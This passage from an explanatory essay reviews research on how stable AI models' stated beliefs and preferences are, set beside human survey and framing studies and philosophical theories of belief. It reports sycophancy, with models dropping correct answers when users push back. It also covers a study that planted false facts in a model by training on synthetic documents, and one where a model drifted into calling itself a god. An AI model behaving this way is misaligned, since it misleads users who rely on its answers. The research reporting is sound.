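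Opus 4's wellbeing score averaged 178, but it averaged 204 when the model had to put its answers in a code block, which should have no bearing on wellbeing. Sonnet 3.7's average went from 210 to 253 when it had to assess an unrelated dialogue first. Scores within one condition typically varied by only 4 to 12 points, so chance doesn't explain these shifts. Each version of the prompt produced a fairly consistent self-description, but the descriptions differed between versions, so a test that used only one version would have made the answers look stable.

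Newer models seem harder to sway, according to material on the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes a test of preferences between pairs of tasks. *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the card, reports that the test used 3,600 tasks, and that a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether models chose it. Companion notes, *Section 5*, report that nudging changed the model's statements about itself less than it changed those of earlier models, and that the model's stated preferences correlated with internal representations of emotions. *Eleos AI Research* reports that the outside organisation of the same name interviewed the model and found it much less suggestible than Opus 4 about its own welfare.

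These comparisons with earlier models show improvement, but not how often a leading question still sways the answer. Training could also make answers steady without making them accurate. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on a later model, argues that the model seems better at giving the right answers to test questions, which would improve its results whatever its condition.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a model that doubts its own self-reports and repeatedly asks researchers to check them against its internal states. Its preferences also differ from those of earlier models. It likes creative and narrative tasks more than Claude Opus 4.8 did and is somewhat more willing to put helping the user before its own circumstances. A preference found in one version of Claude may therefore not carry over to the next.

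### Which preferences have held

Strong preferences between clearly different outcomes or tasks have been the most stable in tests. In larger models, they mostly form a consistent ranking and stay the same when the options are reordered. The evidence that they also stay the same when the question is reworded is good for GPT-4o but weaker for newer models. Preferences between nearly equal options often depend on the order in which the options are listed. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country disappeared when it could give a neutral answer. Several models' generosity depended on how the researchers described their role, and trivial additions to the prompt changed ratings of wellbeing.

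The evidence is weakest on whether models keep their preferences when they have to pay for them. Opus 4 still chose its favourite topics when they came at a price, but the price was low and the currency had no clear value. A better test would raise the price in small steps until the model switched, then repeat this with other wordings and with the options reversed. If the model switched at about the same price each time, researchers would have much better grounds for saying that it preferred one option, and by how much.

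## Looking for a steady state behind unsteady answers

Someone who gives in to a pushy salesman may still think the price is too high. If something inside an assistant likewise stays the same while its answers change, the changes are weaker evidence that it has no view. Researchers have looked for such a steady state in the reasoning models write before answering and in their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

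### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, tested how often a model's reasoning stays right when its answer goes wrong. They asked Qwen3-32B 700 general-knowledge questions and challenged it eight times on each, with doubts, appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers. A judge model read only the reasoning and recorded which answer it reached. In one case, the user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsil tissue is found. The model went through the options again in its reasoning and correctly concluded that the answer was C, but then gave D in its reply.

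When the model first gave up a right answer, its reasoning still reached that answer in 51% of cases (95% confidence interval 39% to 62%). With the reasoning step switched off, this share fell to 13%, although the model gave up right answers more often. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between the answer the model reaches and the one it gives. The share may also have fallen because a model with no separate place to reason has fewer places to state the right answer.

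A model's written reasoning may not be what produces its reply. When the researchers had the model rewrite its answers to match its reasoning, accuracy fell. They explain that reasoning written under pressure also contains the user's wrong suggestion.

### What a probe measures

A probe reads the activations directly. To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on many statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and save the activations for each. If h is the list of activations for one statement, training finds a list of weights w and a constant b so that

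p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The model itself doesn't change. The researchers check the probe on statements it hasn't seen, preferably on other subjects, before they apply it to the statements they care about.

Because h usually contains thousands of numbers, a probe can pick up almost any regularity that separates the two groups. True statements may be more common in the training text, or fit better with other statements, and a probe that detected either property could pass the check. Even a probe that detects truth doesn't show that the model uses the information.

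In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict which of Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were right, then asked the questions again without changing the probe. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's reading rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer. So the reading unexpectedly followed whichever answer the model was settling on, right or wrong. Results from Llama 3 8B gave some support for this pattern, but it didn't hold up on new questions for four other models.

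Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for a belief-like representation, in addition to accuracy. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these four criteria to several models. In large models, probes separated true from false statements well, and steering along the probes' directions changed behaviour, but coherence was only moderate.

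### Whether a belief survives alongside others

Graded stability is the score that Dies and colleagues adapted from Leitgeb's strict test. For a statement P that the model believes,

γ(P) = (number of statements x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X),

where X contains every other statement that the model doesn't reject, and t is the threshold for belief. If X has 100 statements and P stays above the threshold given 88 of them, P scores 0.88.

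The researchers used a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. They trained the "neither" category on invented examples, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The statements sorted as true counted as beliefs, and X included these and the "neither" statements. The threshold was the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave any belief, which can be as low as a third because there are three categories. They estimated Pr(P | x) by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

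In 11 of the 12 models, beliefs about cities had higher median stability than those about medicines or word definitions. Stability didn't consistently increase with model size, which ranged up to 72 billion parameters. The probability of a statement taken alone accounted for only 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability, so the stability score isn't simply another measure of confidence.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities pushed the scores towards 1, so the average of 0.88 for cities depends partly on the estimation method. Most of the statements in X are also irrelevant to P. For example, X may include the statement that Surat is in India when P is about Oslo. A low score may therefore reflect the effect of irrelevant text on the reading rather than conflicting beliefs in the model. *Truth-value judgment in language models*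 (2024) found that contexts that should have made no difference had a sizeable effect on probe readings in four models.

Dies and colleagues also checked whether the less stable beliefs gave way more under pressure. They paired beliefs that a model found about equally probable but that differed in stability, asked whether each was true, and challenged the answer three times. If u₀ is the probability of the model's first answer and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are its probabilities after each challenge, then

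movement = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3.

A model whose confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.8, then 0.6, then up to 0.7 has a movement of 0.13. Increases in confidence count too, so movement doesn't measure how much a model gives in.

In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. It included zero in 24 and was entirely below zero in one. The direction of the effect is probably real. If the combinations were independent coin tosses, a split of 30 to 6 or better would come up less than once in 10,000 tries, although they aren't independent, because related models responded to the same statements. The effect is also small, with a median difference of one to three percentage points, so the score is of little use for predicting whether a particular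 answer will change.

### Invented cities and familiar fiction

Some material unsettles true beliefs more than other material. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of familiar fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and unfamiliar inventions like Norminsk. The researchers tested 16 models by placing 100 statements of one kind before a question about whether a true statement was correct.

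The models stopped accepting 36.3% of all the true statements about cities after the unfamiliar inventions, compared with 26.1% after the fiction. They hadn't accepted many of those statements in the first place. Of the ones they had accepted, they gave up 59% after the inventions and 43% after the fiction. They also gave up more statements after the inventions in the other two subjects, though the gaps were smaller. Some of the loss may come from adding any text at all, because the original questions had no text before them and the researchers didn't try putting 100 ordinary true statements there.

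A version of the test with probes gave the same ranking. The gap was widest for word definitions, where the probe stopped classing 32.7% of all the true statements as true when the test used the unfamiliar inventions, and 4.1% when it used the fiction. As shares of the statements the probe had originally classed as true, the drops were 47% and 6%. The result shows that the model's activations don't cleanly separate true definitions from plausible nonsense. It doesn't show that the model gave up any beliefs, because the researchers relabelled the inventions as true and retrained the probe without changing the model's activations.

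The most fragile subject also differed between the two versions. It was word definitions in the probe test and cities in the models' answers. A clear internal boundary between true and false therefore doesn't guarantee steady answers.

### Answers that repeat perfectly and still collapse

Repeated sampling can make an answer look firmer than it is. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

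Xu and colleagues suspected that an answer would be more robust if the model also knew the facts around it. They asked about eight related questions for each fact and calculated a neighbourhood score,

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₀ is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. If a model always gets the main question right but gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. The related questions only measure how well the fact is anchored. The misleading material came separately.

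Among perfectly repeatable answers, those with higher neighbourhood scores were more resistant to misleading context. When other agents gave misleading answers or talked about the wrong person, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 29% on roughly the lowest-scoring third of the facts and by 18% on the highest-scoring third. Both falls are much smaller than the one in the first test, so the 33.8% figure doesn't apply to every misleading context. It is also reasonable to give some weight to several apparently independent sources when they agree on an obscure fact.

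Asking the model to reconsider reduced the fall in the lowest-scoring group from 29% to 16%. If a model can recover the right answer without new evidence, it probably still had the information when it first answered wrongly.

### Planting a false fact

Another approach is to give a model a false belief and see what makes it last. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this to Llama 3.3 70B with 24 claims. Some were plausible (a golfer had turned down a move to another league in 2022), and others were absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

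The researchers used three methods. The first was prompting, using the most convincing of 20 prompts that presented the claim as true. The second was editing selected weights directly. The third was training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with ordinary web text. These documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, were written as if the claim were true.

Editing performed poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false claims in related tasks, but often abandoned them when told to answer from common sense or when another model argued against them over four turns. The models trained on documents kept most of their false beliefs and often argued back, though they gave up the absurd ones more easily. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference. A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F considered both temperatures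 but still chose 450°F.

Standard truth probes didn't predict which beliefs would persist under challenge. The probes mostly classified the false claims as true and the real facts as false in both the prompted models and those trained on documents, even though the prompted beliefs often collapsed.

The researchers then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to find any direction that separated planted falsehoods from true statements across many subjects. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those the model had learned from documents. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that difference.

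A model could also use a planted belief in one task but not in another. One model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Playing a part

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for the same kind of gap in role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, ten of them historical figures. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light waves travel through an "aether". They scaled the probe's readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

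Prompting barely moved the readings, so the researchers also tried training. The lighter version trained the model on 300 sample answers written in character. The deeper version trained it towards a written description of the character's outlook, then on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, they included a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. To test the false claims, they had each model state one, then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

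| Training | Rise in probe reading | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light character training | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because that model was tested on different statements, and its probe figure comes from claims that denied atrocities or endorsed those responsible. After light training, the model often withdrew the old belief while staying in character, which suggests it was role-playing. After deeper training, it defended most of the claims, although the probe's reading rose only slightly.

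Within the lightly trained characters, the model was more likely to defend claims with higher probe readings, but the average correlation was only 0.21. The probe may also respond to plausibility. The characters' false beliefs averaged 0.43 after light training, only 0.05 higher than before, so their readings were well above zero to begin with. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

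Their finding on prompts differs from that of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts did make falsehoods read as true, but the prompts had different purposes. Slocum and colleagues were trying to convince the model of a claim. The role-play prompts gave it a character, and a model can play Darwin without any new reason to accept the aether.

Even a belief that comes from training may depend on which character the model is playing. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents describing Qwen3 as believing a false claim. The model acted on the claim only when its prompt identified it as Qwen3.

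### When the internal reading changes too

The strongest evidence against a steady inner state comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual "yes" and "no" answers. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few examples, the probe's readings reversed. This first probe might only have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a second one that also worked on opposite day.

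The researchers then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about each conversation's topic reversed. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

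In a scripted debate about whether language models are conscious, the probe readings swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play. They may be right, but a state that changes with the model's role isn't a steady view underlying those roles. The reversals also weaken the case for relying on probes, because a direction that tracks truth at the start of a conversation may track something else by the end.

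The experiments covered only a few conversations, some of them extreme, and the smallest Gemma model barely changed. It's also unclear why these readings reversed while those for historical characters hardly moved. One possible reason is that the model had apparently already made the disputed claims in Lampinen's conversations, whereas Sturgeon's prompts only described a character.

Ordinary pressure can also show up in a model's activations. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that probes reading the activations at each sentence of a model's reasoning accounted for up to 74% of the variation in how strongly it leaned towards a user's wrong answer over the right one. So sometimes the model moves towards the user's answer while it reasons, and in other cases, like the tonsil question, only the final reply changes.

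### Very little of this concerns opinions

Nearly all of these experiments used facts, because a truth probe needs statements that researchers can label true or false. That rules out questions like whether a city should ban cars. Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test normative beliefs. When Pradhan and colleagues looked for models' positions on contested questions, they had to use the models' own forced choices as labels.

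A few results cover more than facts. Lampinen and colleagues also trained a probe on questions about ethics, and its readings reversed on opposite day too, though they didn't repeat this with the better kind of probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Its measure, AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic example above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes scored above 0.9 on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on. On the other kind, their scores fell by only 0.06 and 0.07 in Gemma 3 12B, but by 0.22 and 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B.

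Findings about giving in on facts may therefore carry over to opinions in some models and not in others. But these probes detect when a model gives in, not the opinion it held beforehand. To look for that opinion, researchers could train a probe on a model's forced choices about policy, then track the probe's output while a user objects without giving reasons. If the output stayed on the original side while the replies changed, and the replies returned to that side when the user stopped objecting, that would be much better evidence of a steady opinion than any result from tests on facts.

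## How people's opinions fare under the same tests

People also change their answers when someone rewords a question, reorders a list or surrounds them with others who disagree. That suggests a reply to the argument from instability, known as a parity argument because it holds people and machines to the same standard:

1. People's answers shift with wording, order and pressure.
2. We still say that people have beliefs and preferences.
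3. Therefore shifts of this kind don't, by themselves, show that assistants have none.

The conclusion depends on how closely the shifts in assistants' answers resemble those in people's. If assistants change their answers far more than people do, or in response to things that would never move a person, the human cases give little reason to discount that instability. Step 2 is also open to doubt, because survey researchers have long suspected that some people answer questions on which they have no opinion.

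### What moves people's answers

In experiments described in their 1981 book on survey questions, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of the same sample. Americans were about 20 percentage points more willing to "not allow" public speeches against democracy than to "forbid" them, though the two policies are the same. Question order also changed answers. About 55% would let communist reporters into the United States when asked that first, compared with about 75% when first asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. The shift caused by question order is easier to defend, since the earlier question reminds people of a principle of fairness that also applies to the later one.

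In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, also from 1981, people choose between two programmes for an outbreak expected to kill 600. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under that programme, 22% chose it. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) lists these figures beside Anton Kühberger's 1998 review of 136 framing studies, which found a much smaller average effect (d = 0.31). If people would otherwise split evenly, that is a gap of about 15 points, such as 58% against 42%.

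Solomon Asch tested the effect of group pressure in the 1950s by asking people which of three lines matched another after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the error about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one actor gave the right answer, according to Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*.

An experiment on moral opinions produced the most surprising reversals. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). They then asked participants to read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. A hidden paper slip had reversed the meaning of two of these statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared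 to have agreed that it should be permitted to do so.

People caught only 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Most participants (69%) missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice reversals of stronger ratings, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their original rating was a 1 or a 9.

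The participants saw what looked like their own recent answer, which is decent evidence of what they think, so this wasn't pressure in the usual sense. But they then gave reasons for a view they hadn't expressed, much as an assistant argues for eggs after a nearly random draw put "eggs" in its reply.

Hall and colleagues considered treating such reversals as proof that the attitudes weren't real, but were reluctant to because it would mean that about half the Swedish population had no articulated attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day. Anyone who says that AI assistants hold no opinions because they can be led to argue both sides faces the same difficulty.

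### No opinion, mixed opinions, or opinions made on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse was more willing to conclude that people had no opinion. In a 1964 essay, he examined a survey that had put the same policy questions to the same Americans at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing coins. Converse proposed that most people had either a firm opinion or none. If s is the share with a firm opinion, and everyone else answers at random, then

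share who stay on the same side = s + (1 − s)/2.

With 13 in 20 staying put, s is 30%.

Converse could predict people's latest answers just as well from their interview four years earlier as from the one two years earlier. This suggests that they weren't gradually changing their minds, since their answers would then have moved further in four years than in two. He also considered whether vague questions explained the instability, but people who had shown a particular interest in a subject gave much steadier answers to the same questions about it. Party loyalties were also steadier than opinions on policy.

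John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a kinder explanation in 1992, arguing that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose that 70% of the considerations in each person's head favour one side of a question, and that people recall three at random and go with the majority. They will pick their usual side 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). They will stay on the same side from one interview to the next 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), close to Converse's 13 in 20, even though everyone in this example leans towards one side.

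A third interview wouldn't show which explanation is right, because under both, about half of people would be on the same side all three times. A person asked 100 times would remember their earlier answers, so the explanations are easier to tell apart in an assistant, which can be asked in many fresh conversations. Its answers would split about evenly if it answered at random, and about 78 to 22 if it resembled the people in this example.

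This theory also explains why question wording and order affect answers, since they influence what comes to mind. But it doesn't fit every opinion. Zaller later acknowledged that the model he had built on it leaves out attitudes that are harder to shape, such as those of people who care about one particular issue.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked, instead of recalling ones they already have. In the classic experiments, people consider two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a slim chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the long shot. Naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. Each way of asking gives fairly regular answers, so the responses aren't random, but these people may have had no settled preference between the bets before anyone asked. GPT-4o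 may construct its ranking of lives by country in the same way.

### Yes and no

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* was an early comparison of models with people. The researchers gave nine models 2,578 pairs of survey questions, covering five effects known from human surveys, such as the difference between "forbid" and "not allow". No model showed the human pattern on all five. Typing errors and scrambled letters changed the models' answers but not people's. People are more affected by wording when they feel less confident, but the models weren't more affected when they were less certain. The researchers relied on earlier studies for the human results, and the models, versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now outdated.

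For *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models, then ran further studies. One dilemma was whether to leave an important call to help a roommate. Someone who says "no" when asked whether to leave the call should say "yes" when asked whether to stay on it, but the models often said "no" to both questions.

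404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the size of the effect on everyday dilemmas modelled on a Reddit forum. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In questions about helping others, people made the altruistic choice about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose altruism about half the time when it required action, but did so 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. These are large differences on questions that people ask assistants in earnest, and they show that those models, at least, were less consistent than people here.

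A follow-up study, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), suggests that the models' moral views may be steadier than their yes-or-no answers. It put 20 dilemmas to ten newer models in 1.35 million trials. A "no" can reflect rejection of the proposal, a pull towards the word itself or towards its place in the list, so Huang varied these separately. On a scale where the largest possible pull is 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.91 towards "no", with 0.70 coming from the word and 0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no overall pull towards either word. But when Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, the model leaned by 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever course of action that favoured.

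The models were much more consistent when they rated each course of action on a scale from −1 to 1. Their scores typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions of the question. Decisions they stated in free text mostly agreed with these ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. So a model may have a fairly settled view of a dilemma even if its yes-or-no answers are unreliable. People's answers shifted much less in the same yes-or-no format, but that difference may not mean that the models' views are less settled.

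### Gains and losses

Results are more mixed for the disease problem and similar problems. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 360 people and 20 models. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems before answering, were hardly affected by the order of the options or by whether the question was worded in terms of gains or losses. Conversational models were strongly affected by both, and people were closer to the reasoning models.

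But Ge and colleagues compared the share of people who chose each gamble with how often a single model chose it when asked repeatedly. If a rewording led 30 people in 100 to switch from A to B and 30 others to switch from B to A, the group's shares would stay the same even though most people had changed their answers. The result therefore shows that framing moved the human average less than it moved these conversational models, but not how often individual people switched.

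*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested the original disease problem and three similar ones. All six models chose the safe option less often when the question described losses rather than gains, with reasoning switched off in the one model that offered that setting. The gaps ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 50 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

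Among 198 students, the gap between the gain and loss problems was 19 points when they decided after reading little or no extra information. Wording may not explain all of it, because the students always saw the gain problems first and the loss problems were about different subjects. Chandramouli and Gernand avoided this flaw with the models by writing every problem both ways. When the models could read four cards of detail about the options, the gap fell to 10 points or less for four of them but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed a model towards the safe option under either wording.

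Models have also been trained on accounts of these experiments, which human subjects generally haven't read. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the sure option, whether the outcomes were worded as gains or losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the model still chose it 99% of the time for gains but only 38% for losses. The effect was even larger on invented scenarios that weren't about medicine, so the model wasn't just repeating the textbook figures. It may have been imitating how people are supposed to behave in such experiments. If so, its reversal isn't an independent case of the human weakness and can't be used as one in a parity argument.

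When models are used to simulate people, they tend to exaggerate how strongly people react. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared real and simulated reactions to news stories framed in different ways. The stories moved real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. When a Qwen model simulated people from demographic descriptions alone, their opinions moved by 0.64, although the model predicted fairly well which stories would have larger effects.

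### Company, persuasion and swapped choices

Models can appear to conform less than people. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants, on tasks that included a written version of Asch's line-judgment test. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned first. Both rates are well below the 32% Asch found in people.

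A single ally removed most of the conformity in Asch's experiment but made little difference to the models. When the researchers told a model that the others belonged to its own group, it conformed 16.7% of the time, and this fell only to 16.4% when one member of that group answered correctly. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that social pressure has no meaningful counterpart for a language model. Asch's subjects could see the right line and may have gone along with the group to avoid standing out. A model may instead treat seven matching answers as evidence, so similar rates of conformity could have quite different causes.

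Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the swapped-choice test for people who compare AI replies. Fifty participants picked the better of two replies and then explained their choice, but on 200 occasions the page showed them the reply they had rejected. They missed 91% of the swaps. Wu then calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

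That comparison favours the models, since their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation, while the people had to rely on memory. When DeepSeek-R1's earlier message contained its choice but no reasons, it accepted the false report 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu reported the choices correctly but pressed the models to change them, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. The people faced no such pressure, so we don't know whether they would have changed their choices as often.

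Models also differ from people in which arguments persuade them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. They gave eight models the posts and 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. The models had to play the poster and say whether a given reply changed their view.

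The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the real outcome 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People tended to be persuaded by arguments that brought in new material, while the models favoured arguments that stayed close to the original post. But the models were playing a stranger who held different opinions from theirs, and another person might not have guessed much better. The study is therefore better evidence of how well models imitate people than of how they revise their own views.

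### What people have besides their answers

A person's answers are only part of the evidence about what they believe. Someone who wavers when an interviewer asks about banning cars may still cycle to work, sign a petition or vote against the mayor. They also live with the results, because they breathe the air and pay the parking charges. An assistant that gives way on the same question has no commute to change and usually faces no consequences. This difference isn't absolute, since Hall and colleagues note that people's stated attitudes often fail to predict what they do, and assistants that carry out tasks now produce some behavior to check. But in most experiments on models, the answers are the only evidence.

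An experiment's effects also stay with people after it ends. Wu cites earlier research in which secretly reversed political attitudes later shifted people's voting intentions. An assistant normally returns to its baseline answers in the next conversation, which makes it more stable than a person in one respect but also unable to learn from having been talked into something.

The largest gap in the evidence is on persistent objections, because neither Tang and colleagues nor Sokol and colleagues tried their long arguments on people. Asch's subjects judged lines rather than policies, and they faced a unanimous group rather than one person who kept insisting. A fair comparison would give people and assistants the same questions and objections, count changes person by person, and ask again the next day. If a person then went back to their first answer, that would suggest they had only been humouring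 the questioner. We would learn almost nothing from asking an assistant again, because a new conversation restores its first answer whether or not it had been persuaded.

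## Whether unstable answers can express beliefs and preferences

How much wavering is compatible with having a belief depends on what a belief is, so the parity argument can't settle the question. Philosophers disagree widely about what a belief requires, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes the two extremes. On a very loose theory, even a chess computer has beliefs. On a detailed theory modelled on human psychology, believers feel discomfort when evidence contradicts them, so a system that felt none might have no beliefs at all.

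Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that critics make a mistake before they appeal to any theory. They call it the "performance–existence fallacy", inferring from a system's poor performance that it lacks a mental capacity altogether. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they have said, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and plans. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans can't have minds because we don't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

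This reply works well against anyone who treats a few blunders as proof that an assistant believes nothing, but less well against the argument from instability. Interpretationists and dispositionalists think that a belief largely consists in a pattern of speech and conduct, so the absence of any such pattern would count against the belief itself. A child who invents a story about a dragon still looks for her shoes where she left them, so her conduct shows what she believes even when her story doesn't. Critics of AI belief need to show that assistants lack this sort of regularity, and defenders need to identify where it occurs.

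### Role play and the search for a goal

Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if the belief were true. Carrying an umbrella is evidence that a woman expects rain only if she also wants to stay dry. So to interpret an assistant, an observer has to find at least one goal that its replies consistently serve.

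Sensitivity to prompts makes such a goal hard to find. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain this sensitivity as role play. A model continues a text in the character it has been playing, and each conversational turn can add to that character or overwrite it. A user can therefore lead the model, even by accident, into a role its developers never intended. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor. They say that its characters can appear to have beliefs and preferences, but that the underlying model has no beliefs, preferences or "true authentic voice".

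One of their examples is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. It says that France are the champions, which looks like an honest mistake. On their account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018.

An interpretationist needn't accept that this rules out belief. If the model names France as champions however the question is worded, and also says that France will be the defending champions at the next tournament, then ascribing the belief that France are champions predicts its replies as well as it would predict a person's. On this theory, it doesn't matter how the model produces those replies. Role play is a problem for interpretationists only if the role keeps changing. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before post-training. Post-training gives an assistant a default character, which makes its role steadier, though long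 conversations can still change it.

Shanahan (2024) has since said, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, that he never meant to claim that these systems can't have beliefs, and that his concern is when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks it applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and adjust what they do. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. The word fits better as developers add images, web access, the ability to run code, and eventually a body.

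Many assistants now have several of these abilities, so by Shanahan's standard the word needs fewer caveats than before. But this helps more with factual beliefs than with opinions, because looking in the pot settles whether it's full, while no similar check settles whether a city should ban cars.

### Separate agents or a hidden aim

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to defend the view that AI models have beliefs even if their behaviour is unstable, though they don't claim that either settles the matter. One accepts the instability but treats each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. A model that writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in another would then be two agents, and the chess player would want to win and have no interest in poetry.

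This works for an assistant that favours a moratorium on data centres in one conversation and opposes it in another, but it doesn't explain a reversal within a single conversation, like Claude's in the Sanders interview. A defender could reply that one agent can change its mind. That is plausible when the user has offered a good argument, but much less so for the models that alternately accepted and rejected a false statement as a user repeated it.

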